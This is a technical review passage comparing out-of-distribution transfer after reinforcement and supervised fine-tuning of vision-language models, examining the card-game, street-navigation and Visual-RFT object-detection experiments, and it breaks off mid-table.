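# Out-of-distribution transfer in vision-language models after reinforcement fine-tuning and supervised fine-tuning

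## What are the two kinds of fine-tuning, and what counts as transfer?

A vision-language model (VLM) is a neural network that takes images and text as input and writes text. Developers first pretrain it on a very large, mixed collection of pictures and documents, then fine-tune it for narrower tasks, such as reading charts or finding an object in a photograph. Fine-tuning, also called post-training, comes in two main kinds. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to reproduce reference answers. In reinforcement fine-tuning, usually shortened to RL, the model writes its own answers, a program or another model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely.

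Both methods can raise accuracy on cases that resemble the training cases. Out-of-distribution transfer is a model's ability to still do a task it has learned when the rules or the kind of picture change. *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) compared the two methods on a card game and on street navigation, and its title became the field's slogan. Researchers have since disputed whether the difference in transfer comes from the methods or from the prompts, training data and checkpoints (saved states of a model) used in the comparisons.

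### The parts that fine-tuning can change

Most current VLMs have three parts. A vision encoder turns the image into lists of numbers called features, an adapter converts these into a form that a language model can process, and the language model writes the answer. Alibaba's *Qwen2.5-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes a typical design. The encoder cuts the image into patches of 14 by 14 pixels and computes features for each one. The adapter joins the features of four neighbouring patches and passes them through a small two-layer network, whose output has the same size as the vectors that represent words. Each resulting visual token covers 28 by 28 pixels, so a picture of 896 by 896 pixels becomes 1,024 tokens in the prompt. The language model has no other access to the picture. If the features do not distinguish a six from an eight on a playing card, the arithmetic that follows will be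 wrong even if the language model adds correctly.

Some models place the visual tokens in the prompt, while Llama-3.2 feeds them in through cross-attention, extra layers in which the text representations draw on the image representations (*Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Data Visualization Understanding by Vision-Language Models*, 2025). *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes a design with one such layer after every fourth ordinary attention layer of the language model. Chu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.2-Vision-11B, while Lu, Feng and colleagues (2026) used Qwen2.5-VL with 3 and 7 billion parameters in *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?*. When the two groups' results differ, the choice of model is one possible reason.

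Fine-tuning may update all three parts or freeze some of them, leaving their weights unchanged. The Qwen team froze the vision encoder throughout the post-training of Qwen2.5-VL. Chu and colleagues updated all three parts in their main experiments, but froze the encoder, alone or with the adapter, in some additional SFT runs. Lu and colleagues used LoRA, which keeps the original weights fixed and trains small matrices added to them.

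Freezing the encoder seems to make little difference to accuracy on standard benchmarks. *From Seeing to Thinking* (2026) compares frozen and trainable encoders in Qwen2.5-VL-7B on six such benchmarks. With training in stages, average accuracy was 61.89% with a frozen encoder and 62.45% with a trainable one; with the stages merged into one, it was 61.33% and 61.31%. Freezing the encoder might still make a difference when the images change.

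### Learning from reference answers

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and at each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token. SFT needs a dataset $\mathcal{D}$ of prompts $x$ paired with reference answers $y$. For one such pair, with an answer of $T$ tokens, the loss is

$$\ell(\theta) = -\big[\log \pi_\theta(y_1 \mid x) + \log \pi_\theta(y_2 \mid x, y_1) + \dots + \log \pi_\theta(y_T \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{T-1})\big]$$

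and training minimizes its average over the dataset. Here $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, and each $\pi_\theta$ is the probability of the reference answer's next token, given the prompt and the reference tokens before it. A token to which the model already gives probability 0.9 adds about 0.11 to the loss. A token at 0.01 adds 4.6. Training therefore pulls hardest where the reference departs from what the model would have written by itself.

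The loss also doesn't measure whether an answer is correct. If a card problem has two correct formulas and the reference contains one of them, SFT raises the probability of that one and usually lowers the probability of the other. Since every step continues from the reference text, the model is never trained to continue from its own mistakes.

### Learning from scored answers

RL replaces the reference answer with a reward $r(x,y)$. For card games and object location the reward can come from a verifier, a program that checks the answer. The aim is to maximize the expected reward of answers that the model samples itself:

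$$J_{\text{RL}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\; y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\,[\,r(x,y)\,]$$

Developers often add a penalty for drifting away from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually a copy saved before RL began:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RL}}(\theta) = -J_{\text{RL}}(\theta) + \beta\, \mathbb{D}_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

The KL divergence measures how much one model's output probabilities differ from another's, and is zero when they match. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how strongly training penalizes this divergence; Lu and colleagues set it to 0.04.

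An algorithm turns this objective into updates by estimating each answer's advantage, which is how much better the answer scored than expected. The update makes the answer's tokens more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. SFT, in contrast, only makes tokens more likely, gives every reference token the same weight, and trains on text that the model did not write.

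Chu and colleagues used an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, developed on simulated robots and Atari games. They wanted to reuse each batch of samples for several updates, and without a brake this often changed the model destructively. PPO's brake works on the ratio $\rho_t$ between a token's current probability and its probability when the model sampled it:

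$$L^{\text{CLIP}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_t\big[\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\; \text{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\,A_t\big)\big]$$

With $\epsilon = 0.2$, making a token with a positive advantage more than 20% more likely does not increase the objective any further. Schulman and colleagues tested this clipping on seven robotics tasks, with scores scaled so that random behaviour got 0 and the best result got 1. They measured 0.82 with clipping and −0.39 with neither clipping nor a penalty.

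PPO estimates the expected score with a value function, typically a second network that trains alongside the first. In language models that network tends to be about as large as the model itself, as *DeepSeekMath* (2024) points out, and it is awkward to train because the reward usually arrives only at the last token. That paper introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which keeps the clipping and drops the value function. For each prompt GRPO samples a group of $G$ answers and compares each answer's reward $R_k$ with the rest of the group:

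$$A_k = \frac{R_k - \text{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\text{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}$$

Suppose the model writes eight answers to one prompt, the verifier gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and two answers are correct. The mean reward is 2/8 = 0.25. The correct answers lie 0.75 above it and the wrong ones 0.25 below, so the standard deviation is

$$\sqrt{\frac{2 \times 0.75^2 + 6 \times 0.25^2}{8}} = \sqrt{0.1875} \approx 0.433$$

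Each correct answer gets an advantage of 0.75/0.433 ≈ +1.73, and each wrong answer gets −0.25/0.433 ≈ −0.58. Every token of an answer receives that answer's advantage, so a false step that happened to end in the right result gets +1.73 as well. (The calculation divides by the group size, as the formula in *Klear-Reasoner* (2025) does. Software that divides by seven instead of eight would give +1.62 and −0.54.)

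If only one of the eight answers is correct, its advantage is about +2.65. Dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to questions on which the scores vary little, an effect that *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) also describes. If all eight answers get the same score, every advantage is zero.

PPO and GRPO also usually differ in how they apply the KL penalty. PPO for language models commonly subtracts it from the reward at each token, whereas GRPO adds it to the loss. Some developers omit it. *AgentMath* (2025), for example, uses GRPO without the penalty to encourage exploration. "RL" therefore covers different training methods, and a finding about PPO with a value function may not hold for GRPO without a KL term.

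### Kinds of shift

Test cases are in-distribution (ID) when they have the same rule, image type and task as the training cases. They are out-of-distribution (OOD) when they differ from the training cases in a stated respect.

In a rule shift, the instructions change between training and testing. The card game of Chu and colleagues requires a formula that uses four card values once each and equals 24. During training, the prompt sets jack, queen and king all to 10; in the OOD test, it sets them to 11, 12 and 13. With an ace, a three, a six and a king, one solution under the training rule is 10 × 3 − 6 × 1 = 24. Under the test rule, the same formula gives 33, and a correct solution is (13 − 6 + 1) × 3 = 24. The test prompt states the new rule, and the model has to follow it instead of the rule used in training.

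A visual shift changes the images but not the rule. For example, the same researchers trained on black suits and tested on red ones. In a difficulty shift, the test involves larger numbers, more steps or more objects, as when a model trained to count up to five objects must count twelve. In a task shift, the model must solve a different kind of problem, such as counting objects after being trained only to locate them.

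Real tests often mix these kinds of shift. Every OOD card hand in Chu and colleagues' test contains at least one face card, which forces calculations with numbers above 10 that never came up in training. Their rule shift therefore includes a small difficulty shift. Lu and colleagues trained models on grounding, which means returning the image region that a phrase describes, and tested them on two other collections in which both the phrases and the images differ. When scores drop on such a test, it is unclear which change caused the drop.

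### Distance from which data?

In all these experiments, "out-of-distribution" means distant from the fine-tuning data, not new to the model. The *Qwen2.5-VL Technical Report* puts that model's pretraining data at about 4 trillion tokens, including object-location data covering more than 10,000 categories and public pointing and counting data. Some of the data was proprietary, so outsiders cannot check whether it included a given test image or a close match. Red playing cards are probably not new either to a model whose image encoder was trained on 2.5 billion image-text pairs, as reported in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*.

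What counts as out-of-domain can change even between two stages of fine-tuning. *DeepSeekMath* used a wide set of questions for SFT, but the researchers deliberately limited RL to questions related to two mathematics benchmarks. The paper counts all its other benchmarks as out-of-domain.

This affects how to interpret almost every result. When accuracy on red cards falls after training on black ones, the model may have lost an ability it gained in pretraining. When accuracy rises, fine-tuning may have brought out an ability the model already had. To most readers, "generalization" suggests learning a rule from examples and applying it to new situations, which differs somewhat from both of these possibilities.

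### Three measures of transfer

Papers on this subject report transfer in at least three ways: OOD accuracy after training, the change in OOD accuracy since the starting checkpoint, and the gap between ID and OOD accuracy after training. They do not always distinguish between them. The invented numbers below, all in percent or percentage points, show how far the three measures can disagree.

| Method | OOD before | ID after | OOD after | Change in OOD | ID–OOD gap |
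|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 90 | 50 | +10 | 40 |
| B | 40 | 60 | 45 | +5 | 15 |
| C | 55 | 65 | 52 | −3 | 13 |

Methods A and B start from the same checkpoint. A has higher OOD accuracy and improved more on OOD cases, but B has a smaller gap between in-distribution and OOD accuracy, mainly because it learned less of the training task. Judging by the gap would therefore make B look like the better generalizer. Method C starts from a stronger checkpoint and has the highest OOD accuracy and smallest gap of the three, even though training lowered its OOD accuracy. The methods rank C, A, B by OOD accuracy; A, B, C by change in OOD accuracy; and C, B, A by gap.

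Accuracy and change in accuracy can rank two methods differently only when the methods start from different accuracies, so it makes sense to start both from one checkpoint, as Chu and colleagues did. Even with a shared checkpoint, the gap between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy can be misleading. In one SFT run by Lu and colleagues on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, accuracy rose from 78.26% to 85.52% on ordinary ImageNet photographs and from 57.32% to 58.67% on artistic renditions. Measured by change, transfer improved slightly, but the gap widened from about 21 points to about 27. Most of that gap existed before training, presumably because artistic renditions are harder to classify than photographs.

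The change from a shared starting point is the most informative of the three for judging whether training helped or hurt. Someone choosing a model to deploy will care more about the final accuracy.

### What "memorizes" meant

The slogan "SFT memorizes, RL generalizes" rests on accuracy under changed rules and changed images, which rose with further RL and fell with further SFT. Chu and colleagues' main experiments don't measure memorization as they define it in a footnote, which is a model's capacity to produce "near-exact copies of training examples" when prompted. For example, a model might solve a new hand of cards with correct arithmetic but keep counting the king as 10 after the prompt has changed its value to 13. That model is still applying a training rule, not copying a training example, and Chu and colleagues do write elsewhere that SFT appears to memorize "the training rules".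 Low OOD accuracy fits that explanation, but it fits equally well if the model has become worse at reading the cards.

The "SFT" and "RL" models in the slogan both started from a checkpoint trained with a round of SFT. The researchers then continued with more SFT in one arm and PPO in the other, so the RL model had also learned from reference answers.

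## What did the card-game and street-navigation experiments find?

Chu and colleagues posted their comparison in January 2025 and published it later that year at the International Conference on Machine Learning. Both tasks, the card game and street navigation, have a text version and an image version. The text versions serve as a control, because a model that fails on them can't have failed by misreading a picture.

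For each of the four settings, the researchers saved a separate checkpoint of Llama-3.2-Vision-11B after the first round of SFT, then measured accuracy as they continued training from it with SFT or PPO.

### The card game

The researchers designed the card game, GeneralPoints, and modelled it on an earlier game. Each hand has four cards from an ordinary 52-card deck, and a solver program checks beforehand that at least one formula for 24 exists. The text version lists the cards in the prompt, and the image version shows a picture of them. In both versions, the model has to reply in a fixed format that gives the cards, the numbers they stand for, and the formula.

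For example, a hand might contain a king, a four, a two and a five. If the king counts as 10, as in training, 10 + 4 + 2 × 5 = 24 is a solution. If it counts as 13, that formula is invalid because no card is worth 10, and a correct answer is 13 + 4 + 2 + 5 = 24. A model can also use the new value but keep the old operations, which gives 13 + 4 + 2 × 5 = 27.

The verifier scores these mistakes differently. The examples below use the same hand with the king at 13.

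| Answer | Reward | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Legal formula that equals 24 | +5 | 13 + 4 + 2 + 5 |
| Each card used once, wrong total | −1 | 13 + 4 + 2 × 5 |
| A number that is not on the cards | −2 | 10 + 4 + 2 × 5 |
| Any other illegal formula | −3 | 13 + (4 + 2 × 5 |
| No solution within the permitted attempts | −1 | |
| Misread cards (image version only) | a further −1.5 | reading the 5 as a 6 |

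PPO trains the model only on hands played under the training rule. At test time, the scores no longer change the model, and the verifier only has to distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones.

The sample prompts that Chu and colleagues print for the test rule give conflicting values for the face cards. The task description sets jack, queen and king to 11, 12 and 13, but a later line about the output format still counts all three as 10. This may only be a mistake in the paper's figures. If the real prompts had the same line, the model received both rules at once, which could explain some of its failures.

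### Street navigation

*V-IRL* (Yang, Ding and colleagues, 2024) introduced a platform, built on Google's maps and street photographs, that lets a program move through real cities. In its navigation task, a vision model looked for landmarks, such as a named restaurant, and GPT-4 used those findings to choose the next move. Chu and colleagues simplified the task by having a single VLM do both jobs and by limiting the length of straight stretches, so that routes don't become a long series of "forward" moves.

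At each step the model receives the route instructions, a record of its earlier observations and actions, and a grid of four street photographs facing front, right, back and left. The text version replaces the photographs with a written description of the landmarks. The model writes what it observes and which instruction applies now, then turns, moves forward or stops.

In the navigation task, the model chooses among eight compass directions during training, and among left, right, slightly left and slightly right in the test. The instructions in the printed examples contain both kinds of direction, so switching rules doesn't require spatial reasoning. For example, one instruction is to turn right to face north. The answer is "north" under the training rule and "right" under the test rule, so the model only has to pick a different word from the same sentence. The rule shift in the card game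 is more demanding, because a new value for the king usually requires a new formula.

In the navigation task, a correct action receives a reward of +1 and a wrong one −1. The reward is also −1 for running out of attempts and −1.5 for failing to detect the landmarks. An action counts as correct if it matches an expert's recorded route, so PPO gets a reward at every step and not just on arrival. SFT also trains on expert actions, using them as reference answers. Both methods therefore use much the same information about the right move, but PPO applies it to actions the model chose itself.

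### Second attempts and the cost of training

A wrong answer does not end the task immediately. The verifier adds a short message to the prompt, for instance that the formula is incorrect, and the model tries again with its failed answer still in view. It gets up to five attempts at a hand of cards and up to two at a navigation step. At attempt $t$ the input is

$$v_t^{\text{in}} = \big[\,v_0^{\text{in}},\; v_0^{\text{out}}, v_0^{\text{ver}},\; \dots,\; v_{t-1}^{\text{out}}, v_{t-1}^{\text{ver}}\,\big]$$

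where $v_0^{\text{in}}$ is the original prompt, each $v^{\text{out}}$ an earlier answer and each $v^{\text{ver}}$ the verifier's message about it. PPO maximizes the sum of the rewards over all attempts. Suppose that during training the model takes the king for a 13, loses 2 points, and then finds the right formula. It collects −2 + 5 = 3, less than the 5 for solving the hand at once but far more than it would get for failing repeatedly.

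This loop also runs during testing, and a hand of cards counts as solved if any attempt succeeds. The SFT data paired prompts with expert answers and contained no failed attempts, so the revision format was new to the SFT model at test time. Chu and colleagues suspected this might matter and also tried SFT on text-card data that included mistakes and verifier messages, but accuracy under the test rule still fell.

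To compare the two methods at equal cost, the researchers estimated the computation of each. With $N$ parameters and $D$ tokens,

$$X_{\text{SFT}} = 6N\,(D_{\text{init}} + D_{\text{SFT}})$$

$$X_{\text{RL}} = 6N\,(D_{\text{init}} + D_{\text{RL}}) + 2N\,D_{\text{buffer}}$$

$D_{\text{init}}$ covers the first round of SFT, which both methods share. The extra term for RL is the compute used to generate answers to train on, and the researchers estimate $D_{\text{buffer}}$ at about 6 times $D_{\text{RL}}$ for cards and 5.1 times for navigation. Each further training token in the card game therefore takes $6N$ operations under SFT and $6N + 12N = 18N$ under RL. With equal compute, the SFT model trains on three times as many additional tokens as the RL model (2.7 times as many in navigation). SFT was therefore not short of training and, if anything, had more opportunity to fit the training rule.

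### Changed rules

The two fine-tuning methods moved accuracy under the new rules in opposite directions. The card figures below are the percentage of hands solved. The navigation figures are per-step accuracy, the percentage of actions that match the expert's. A second attempt at the same navigation step counts as a separate case.

| Setting | Starting checkpoint | After more RL | After more SFT |
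|---|---|---|---|
| Text cards | 11.5 | 15.0 | 3.4 |
| Image cards | 11.2 | 14.2 | 5.6 |
| Text navigation | 80.8 | 91.8 | 1.3 |
| Image navigation | 35.7 | 45.0 | 2.5 |

The agreement across four settings is the best argument for the slogan. If the differences were noise, RL would probably have done worse in at least one of them. But the RL gains in the card game are small, and even with them the model fails on about 85% of the hands. For a gain of 3 points from 11.2% to be twice its standard error, each checkpoint would have to be tested on about 1,000 hands, assuming a fresh set for each. That calculation accounts for chance differences in the hands dealt, but not for variation between training runs.

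Most of the contrast comes from the losses under SFT. The largest, a drop from 80.8% to 1.3% in text navigation, could result from the single habit of giving turns as compass directions, without any other loss of navigating ability. The routes printed in the paper all begin with a turn, and an episode ends once the model has used up its two attempts. A model that answers the opening turn with a compass direction twice therefore never reaches the steps it could still do, such as moving forward and stopping, which work the same way under both rules.

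A failure that Chu and colleagues print fits this reading. The prompt permits only left, right and their "slightly" versions, but when the instruction is to turn right to face northwest, the model answers "northwest". They add that such failures became more frequent as SFT went on. This is the paper's clearest sign of a model applying its training rule after the prompt has changed it. The failure may also be narrow. The model no longer follows the list of permitted actions, which most people would more readily call a failure to follow instructions than memorization.

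For image navigation, per-step accuracy makes RL look more effective than it was. RL slightly improved that accuracy, to 45%, but finishing a route requires the right action at every step, and under the new rule neither method finished more than 1% of routes. This is roughly what one should expect from 45% per step. If a route had ten steps, each with an independent 45% chance of being right, the model would finish about 0.03% of routes. At the 91.8% that RL reached in the text version, it would finish about 43%.

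### The failure of SFT on image cards

In the image card game, SFT didn't learn the training task well. Chu and colleagues ran ten additional SFT experiments with learning rates from $10^{-4}$ down to $10^{-7}$, some with parts of the model frozen. Accuracy on hands under the training rule didn't rise above 30% in any of them. For RL, they tried two learning rates and easily found one that worked.

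The image-card row in the table is therefore weak evidence that the SFT model memorized a rule and could not adapt to a new one. That claim requires a model that does well under the original rule, and the SFT model did poorly under both. Its drop from 11.2% to 5.6% may have little to do with the change in card values. The text cards are better evidence about rules because the model cannot misread them.

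Chu and colleagues suggest that SFT overfits to the reasoning tokens and neglects the tokens that name the cards, because the reasoning tokens are more numerous. This could plausibly happen because, during SFT, the model predicts the formula with the reference answer's correct card values already in its context. If the model would have misread a five as a six, that error raises the loss only at the few tokens that name the card and doesn't affect the formula that follows. During RL, the model has to build the formula from its own reading, so a misread card usually makes the whole answer wrong. The paper didn't test this explanation, however. Hongsup Shin (2026), writing for the Austin ML Journal Club, complained that the researchers had tuned settings at length without checking their own hypothesis, which seems a fair criticism. One way to test it would be to give the card tokens more weight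 in the SFT loss and see whether accuracy recovers.

### Changed images

In the card game's visual test, which changed the suits from black to red, RL raised accuracy on the red cards from 23.6% to 41.2%, while SFT lowered it to 13.7%. RL's gain of 17.6 points is much larger than its gain under the changed rule and is hard to attribute to chance.

The SFT figure has the same weakness as before, because further SFT made the model worse at the image card game in general. Lower accuracy on red cards therefore may not reflect a failure to transfer a skill learned on black ones. Comparing the drops in accuracy on red and black cards would isolate the effect of colour, which played no part if the two drops were equal.

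For navigation the researchers trained on 1,000 routes in New York and tested on a small benchmark from Yang and colleagues. RL raised the success rate from 16.7% to 77.8%, and SFT lowered it to 11.1%. This is the most spectacular result in the paper, but the benchmark has only 18 routes, two in each of nine cities. The percentages correspond exactly to whole routes:

| Model | Routes completed, of 18 | Success rate | Standard error |
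|---|---|---|---|
| Starting checkpoint | 3 | 16.7% | 8.8 points |
| After more RL | 14 | 77.8% | 9.8 points |
| After more SFT | 2 | 11.1% | 7.4 points |

The standard errors use Chu and colleagues' error-bar formula, $\sqrt{P(1-P)/N}$, with $N = 18$. The decline under SFT is a single route, which is well within the noise and isn't good evidence that SFT damages visual transfer. The gain under RL is eleven routes, well outside the error bars. The nine cities include New York, the training city. Its two routes don't overlap with the training routes, but only the other sixteen routes test transfer to a new city.

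Those sixteen routes are hard for a model trained in New York. Yang and colleagues found that vision models did worse in Lagos, Hong Kong and Buenos Aires, which are all in the small benchmark. They suggested that unfamiliar street scenes and non-English signs might be why.

Chu and colleagues also present the 77.8% as a record, 33.8 points above the previous best of 44%, or 8 of 18 routes. The earlier system used CLIP, a general image-recognition model, to pick out the landmarks and GPT-4 to choose the moves. The comparison is loose because the tests and the training differed. Chu and colleagues used a stricter measure of success, requiring the correct action at every point, whereas Yang and colleagues counted a route as a success if the agent stopped within 25 metres of the destination. But Chu and colleagues also used a simpler version of the task, and their test may have allowed the model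 a second attempt after a wrong move. Their model had practised on a thousand routes, while the earlier system had no such practice.

When Yang and colleagues supplied GPT-4 with the correct landmarks from map data, it completed all 18 routes. So the instructions were easy enough for a strong language model, and nearly all the difficulty lay in spotting the landmarks in the photographs. A VLM that improves from 3 routes to 14 has very likely become better at finding a named place in a street view, or at connecting what it finds with the instructions. The PPO run penalized missed landmarks directly, which would have encouraged this improvement.

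The RL model handled new cities far better than a new list of actions, although the phrase "RL generalizes" covers both results. In new cities, with the familiar compass directions, it completed 14 of 18 routes. With unfamiliar words for turning, it completed at most 1% of routes, even though the photographs came from the city it had trained in.

### Did RL improve the model's eyesight?

Since a misread card spoils the arithmetic, Chu and colleagues measured card recognition separately from success in the game. They plotted recognition against success for checkpoints from different stages of training, using familiar cases, changed rules and changed colours. Both measures rose with more RL and fell with more SFT.

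Shin counted this among the paper's strongest points and said the improvement came without explicit visual supervision, but the reward table contradicts that. In the image version, the model must list the cards in its reply, and the verifier compares that list with the real cards. A misread hand carries an extra penalty of 1.5 points. RL therefore rewarded correct reading directly, in addition to rewarding a correct formula.

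The improvement is still real, but the penalty weakens the more interesting claim that a model rewarded only for final results will learn to see better as a by-product. Rewarding final results does encourage accurate recognition to some extent, since it is hard to reach 24 with the wrong numbers. It is unknown how much of the improvement came from this and how much from the penalty, but a PPO run without the penalty would separate the two effects.

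SFT also received direct visual supervision, because its reference answers list the correct cards, so the two methods were treated less unequally than it may seem. Recognition still got worse under SFT. The experiment supports the conclusion that, on this task, penalizing the model's own misreadings worked and imitating correct readings didn't.

These findings may not extend far to other kinds of visual tasks. The visual task in GeneralPoints is reading the symbols on four cards. As Shin pointed out, this requires no counting or visual reasoning, and the navigation task likewise supplies explicit turn-by-turn instructions.

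### More attempts, larger gains

The revision loop mattered a good deal for RL. Chu and colleagues trained models on the text card game with a maximum of 1, 3, 5 or 10 attempts per hand, using the same amount of computation each time. Accuracy under the test rule rose by 0.48 percentage points with one attempt, which allowed no revision, and by 5.99 points with ten. They concluded that more verification leads to better generalization.

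Part of this pattern may come from the success measure, which counts a hand as solved if any attempt succeeds. More attempts give a small improvement more chances to produce a solved hand. In the main experiment, the starting checkpoint solved 11.5% of hands within five attempts, or about 2.4% per attempt if the attempts are independent. As a rough illustration, suppose training raises the per-attempt rate by 0.48 points, to about 2.9%, regardless of the number of attempts. The chance of solving a hand within $k$ attempts is $1-(1-p)^k$, where $p$ is the chance per attempt, so the gain in solved hands grows with $k$ even though the gain per attempt stays the same.

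| Maximum attempts | Measured gain (points) | Gain expected from extra chances alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.48 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 2.15 | 1.4 |
| 5 | 2.99 | 2.2 |
| 10 | 5.99 | 3.8 |

The right-hand column is based on two simplifying assumptions, that the test allowed as many attempts as training did and that the model ignores the verifier's messages. Under those assumptions, extra attempts would account for roughly two thirds of the measured gains. The rest could be noise or a real benefit of learning to revise. Either way, in the ablation, a model trained with single attempts, the most common form of RL for language models, showed almost no improvement under the changed card rule.

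### RL without a first round of SFT

Chu and colleagues also ran PPO directly on Llama-3.2, without SFT, in the text card game. Every run failed to improve. The untrained model produced long, unstructured replies and ignored the required format. In one printed example, it proposes a brute-force search and starts writing a Python program for it, but runs out of space before finishing.

PPO can do little with such replies. The verifier has to extract a formula from a reply before it can check the answer. If it never finds one, every reply gets about the same poor score, and the advantages give no useful information. A first round of SFT solves this by teaching the format. Once the model reliably puts a formula where the verifier can extract it, some formulas will be right, and PPO can make those more likely.

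This failure probably has more to do with the model than with RL. Chu and colleagues say on the page accompanying their code that they used the instruction-tuned release of Llama-3.2-Vision in all their experiments, so the model could not keep to the format even after general training in following instructions. They add that other models might not need the first round of SFT. DeepSeek had reported successful RL without it a few days earlier, using a different and much larger model, and Chu and colleagues see no contradiction between the two findings.

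The amount of SFT before RL also mattered. When the researchers started PPO from a checkpoint where SFT had already reduced accuracy on the new navigation rule to below 1%, RL could not restore the lost ability.

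## Does RL transfer better when the task is locating objects?

A formula in the card game either equals 24 or fails, but a model that locates objects can be almost right, as when its box covers all of a dog except the tail. In 2025, three research groups built rewards that give partial credit for close answers. All three applied GRPO directly to a released Qwen model, without the initial SFT that Llama-3.2 had needed for the card game. Qwen models could already write boxes in a readable format, so the verifier could score their answers from the start.

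### How a box becomes a reward

A box consists of four numbers, which give the positions of its edges. Intersection over union (IoU) divides the area that two boxes share by the area they cover together. Suppose the true box measures 100 by 100 pixels, and the model draws a box of the same size 20 pixels too far to the right. The boxes share 80 × 100 = 8,000 pixels and together cover 10,000 + 10,000 − 8,000 = 12,000, so

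$$\text{IoU} = \frac{8{,}000}{12{,}000} \approx 0.67$$

The table gives the IoU for four sideways errors, and the advantage each box would receive if GRPO sampled all four for one prompt.

| Error | IoU | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 pixel | 0.98 | +1.33 |
| 20 pixels | 0.67 | +0.47 |
| 50 pixels | 0.33 | −0.44 |
| 100 pixels | 0 | −1.35 |

The update makes the closer boxes more likely even though none of the four is exact. If the verifier accepted only exact boxes, all four would score 0 and the model would learn nothing from them.

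SFT treats the coordinates as text. Suppose the left edge belongs at 200 and each digit is one token. An answer of 201 has one wrong digit, 199 has three, and 290 has only one, although it is 90 pixels off. The loss depends only on the probability of the reference digits, so it is the same whether the model puts the remaining probability on 201 or on 209. Models can still learn to write boxes this way, but SFT gives no credit for closeness, whereas an IoU reward trains the model on nearly the same quantity that the test measures. If RL does better, this difference in scoring may be the reason, rather than the model learning from its own answers.

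### A few examples of each category

Liu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Visual-RFT*, fine-tuned Qwen2-VL models with 2 and 7 billion parameters on very small training sets. Their reward for detection, which means finding every object of a given category, has three parts:

$$R_d = R_{\text{IoU}} + R_{\text{conf}} + R_{\text{format}}$$

The model writes a confidence $c$ between 0 and 1 next to each box. The verifier matches the boxes to the true ones, sets the IoU of poor matches to zero, and averages the IoU over all the boxes the model drew. The confidence part of the reward averages $c$ for each matched box and $1-c$ for each unmatched one. The format part checks that the model wrote its reasoning and its answer between the required tags.

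Suppose a picture shows two dogs. The model draws a box around one with an IoU of 0.8 and a confidence of 0.9, and another around a cushion with a confidence of 0.3. The IoU part of the reward is (0.8 + 0)/2 = 0.4, and the confidence part is (0.9 + (1 − 0.3))/2 = 0.8. Leaving out the cushion would raise them to 0.8 and 0.9. Missing the second dog does not lower either part, because the averages include only the boxes the model drew. The reward therefore discourages false boxes more than missed objects.

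For classification, the reward is 1 for the right category and 0 for a wrong one, plus the format part.

The detection tests used COCO, a standard collection of everyday photographs, and LVIS, which has many more categories, including rare ones. For COCO, the researchers chose eight categories and trained on 1 to 16 images of each. They also used a collection of anime-style monsters and four classification datasets of flowers, pets, aircraft and cars. The figures below are for the 2B model. Detection scores are mean average precision (mAP), which is high when a model finds most objects, draws few false boxes and gives correct boxes higher confidence than false ones. Classification scores are accuracies.

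| Test | Images per category | Before training | SFT | RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO, 8 categories | 1 | 19.6 | 19.5 | 33.6 |
| COCO, 8 categories | 16 | 19.6 | 31.3 | 46.8 |
| LVIS, 6 rare categories | 1 to 10 | 4.0 | 10.0 | 19.4 |
| Anime monsters, 5 types | 4 | 20.6 | 26.8 | 61.8 |
| Anime monsters, 5 types | 16 | 20.6 | 51.3 | 63.4 |
| Classification, 4 datasets | 1 | 56.0 | 51.7 | 80.3 |
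| Classification, 4 datasets | 16 | 56.0 | 64.0 | 85.3 |

RL did better than SFT in every row. With one image per category, RL raised classification accuracy 24.3 points above the original model's and 28.6 points above SFT's. Partial credit for close answers can't explain that lead, because the classification reward doesn't give any.

These are mostly tests of learning from few examples, not of transfer. The RL and SFT models both trained on the test categories, so only the images were new. Liu and colleagues call the anime monsters out-of-domain because the drawings look unlike ordinary photographs, but they also trained both models on drawings of the same five types. RL's lead fell from 35 points with four drawings per type to 12 with sixteen, but on COCO, more images did not close the gap.

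The car results raise doubts about the SFT training. The original model recognized 56.8% of the cars. After training on one photograph of each type of car, RL reached 93.8% and SFT fell to 30.0%. One photograph can teach little about how a car looks from other angles, so the original model must have known most of these cars already, and RL probably brought that knowledge out. With sixteen photographs of each, SFT reached only 41.5%, still well below the original model. That looks more like a training problem than a failure to generalize. Chu and colleagues tried many settings before accepting a poor SFT result, while Liu and colleagues report one SFT figure per test.

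Part of RL's lead in detection may come from better confidence values rather than better boxes. The mAP scores also depend on confidence, which RL trained directly. SFT has no natural target for confidence because annotated boxes come without it. But RL also led on LISA, where the model must find an object from an indirect description and is scored only on box overlap. After 500 steps on 239 images, the 2B model reached an average IoU of 37.6 with RL and 28.3 with SFT. For the 7B model, the figures were 43.9 and 39.1.

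*Visual-RFT++* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a longer follow-up, reprints most of these results, so it doesn't replicate them independently. It also tests variations of the reward on COCO, with eight images per category. The standard reward, which ignores matches with an IoU below 0.5, gave an mAP of 47.4. Changing that threshold to 0.3 lowered the score to 45.1, and changing it to 0.7 lowered it to 43.6. Halving the weight of any one part of the standard reward lowered the score by 1.7 to 3.4 points. SFT scored 30.2, so RL's lead does not depend on one particular version of the reward. The researchers repeated some of their tool-use experiments with three random seeds, but not the detection experiments.

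### New categories

In another experiment, Liu and colleagues used different categories for training and testing. They trained on about 6,000 annotations covering 65 COCO categories, then tested on 15 other COCO categories and 13 rare ones from LVIS. The scores are again mAP.

| Model | Test categories | Before training | SFT | RL |
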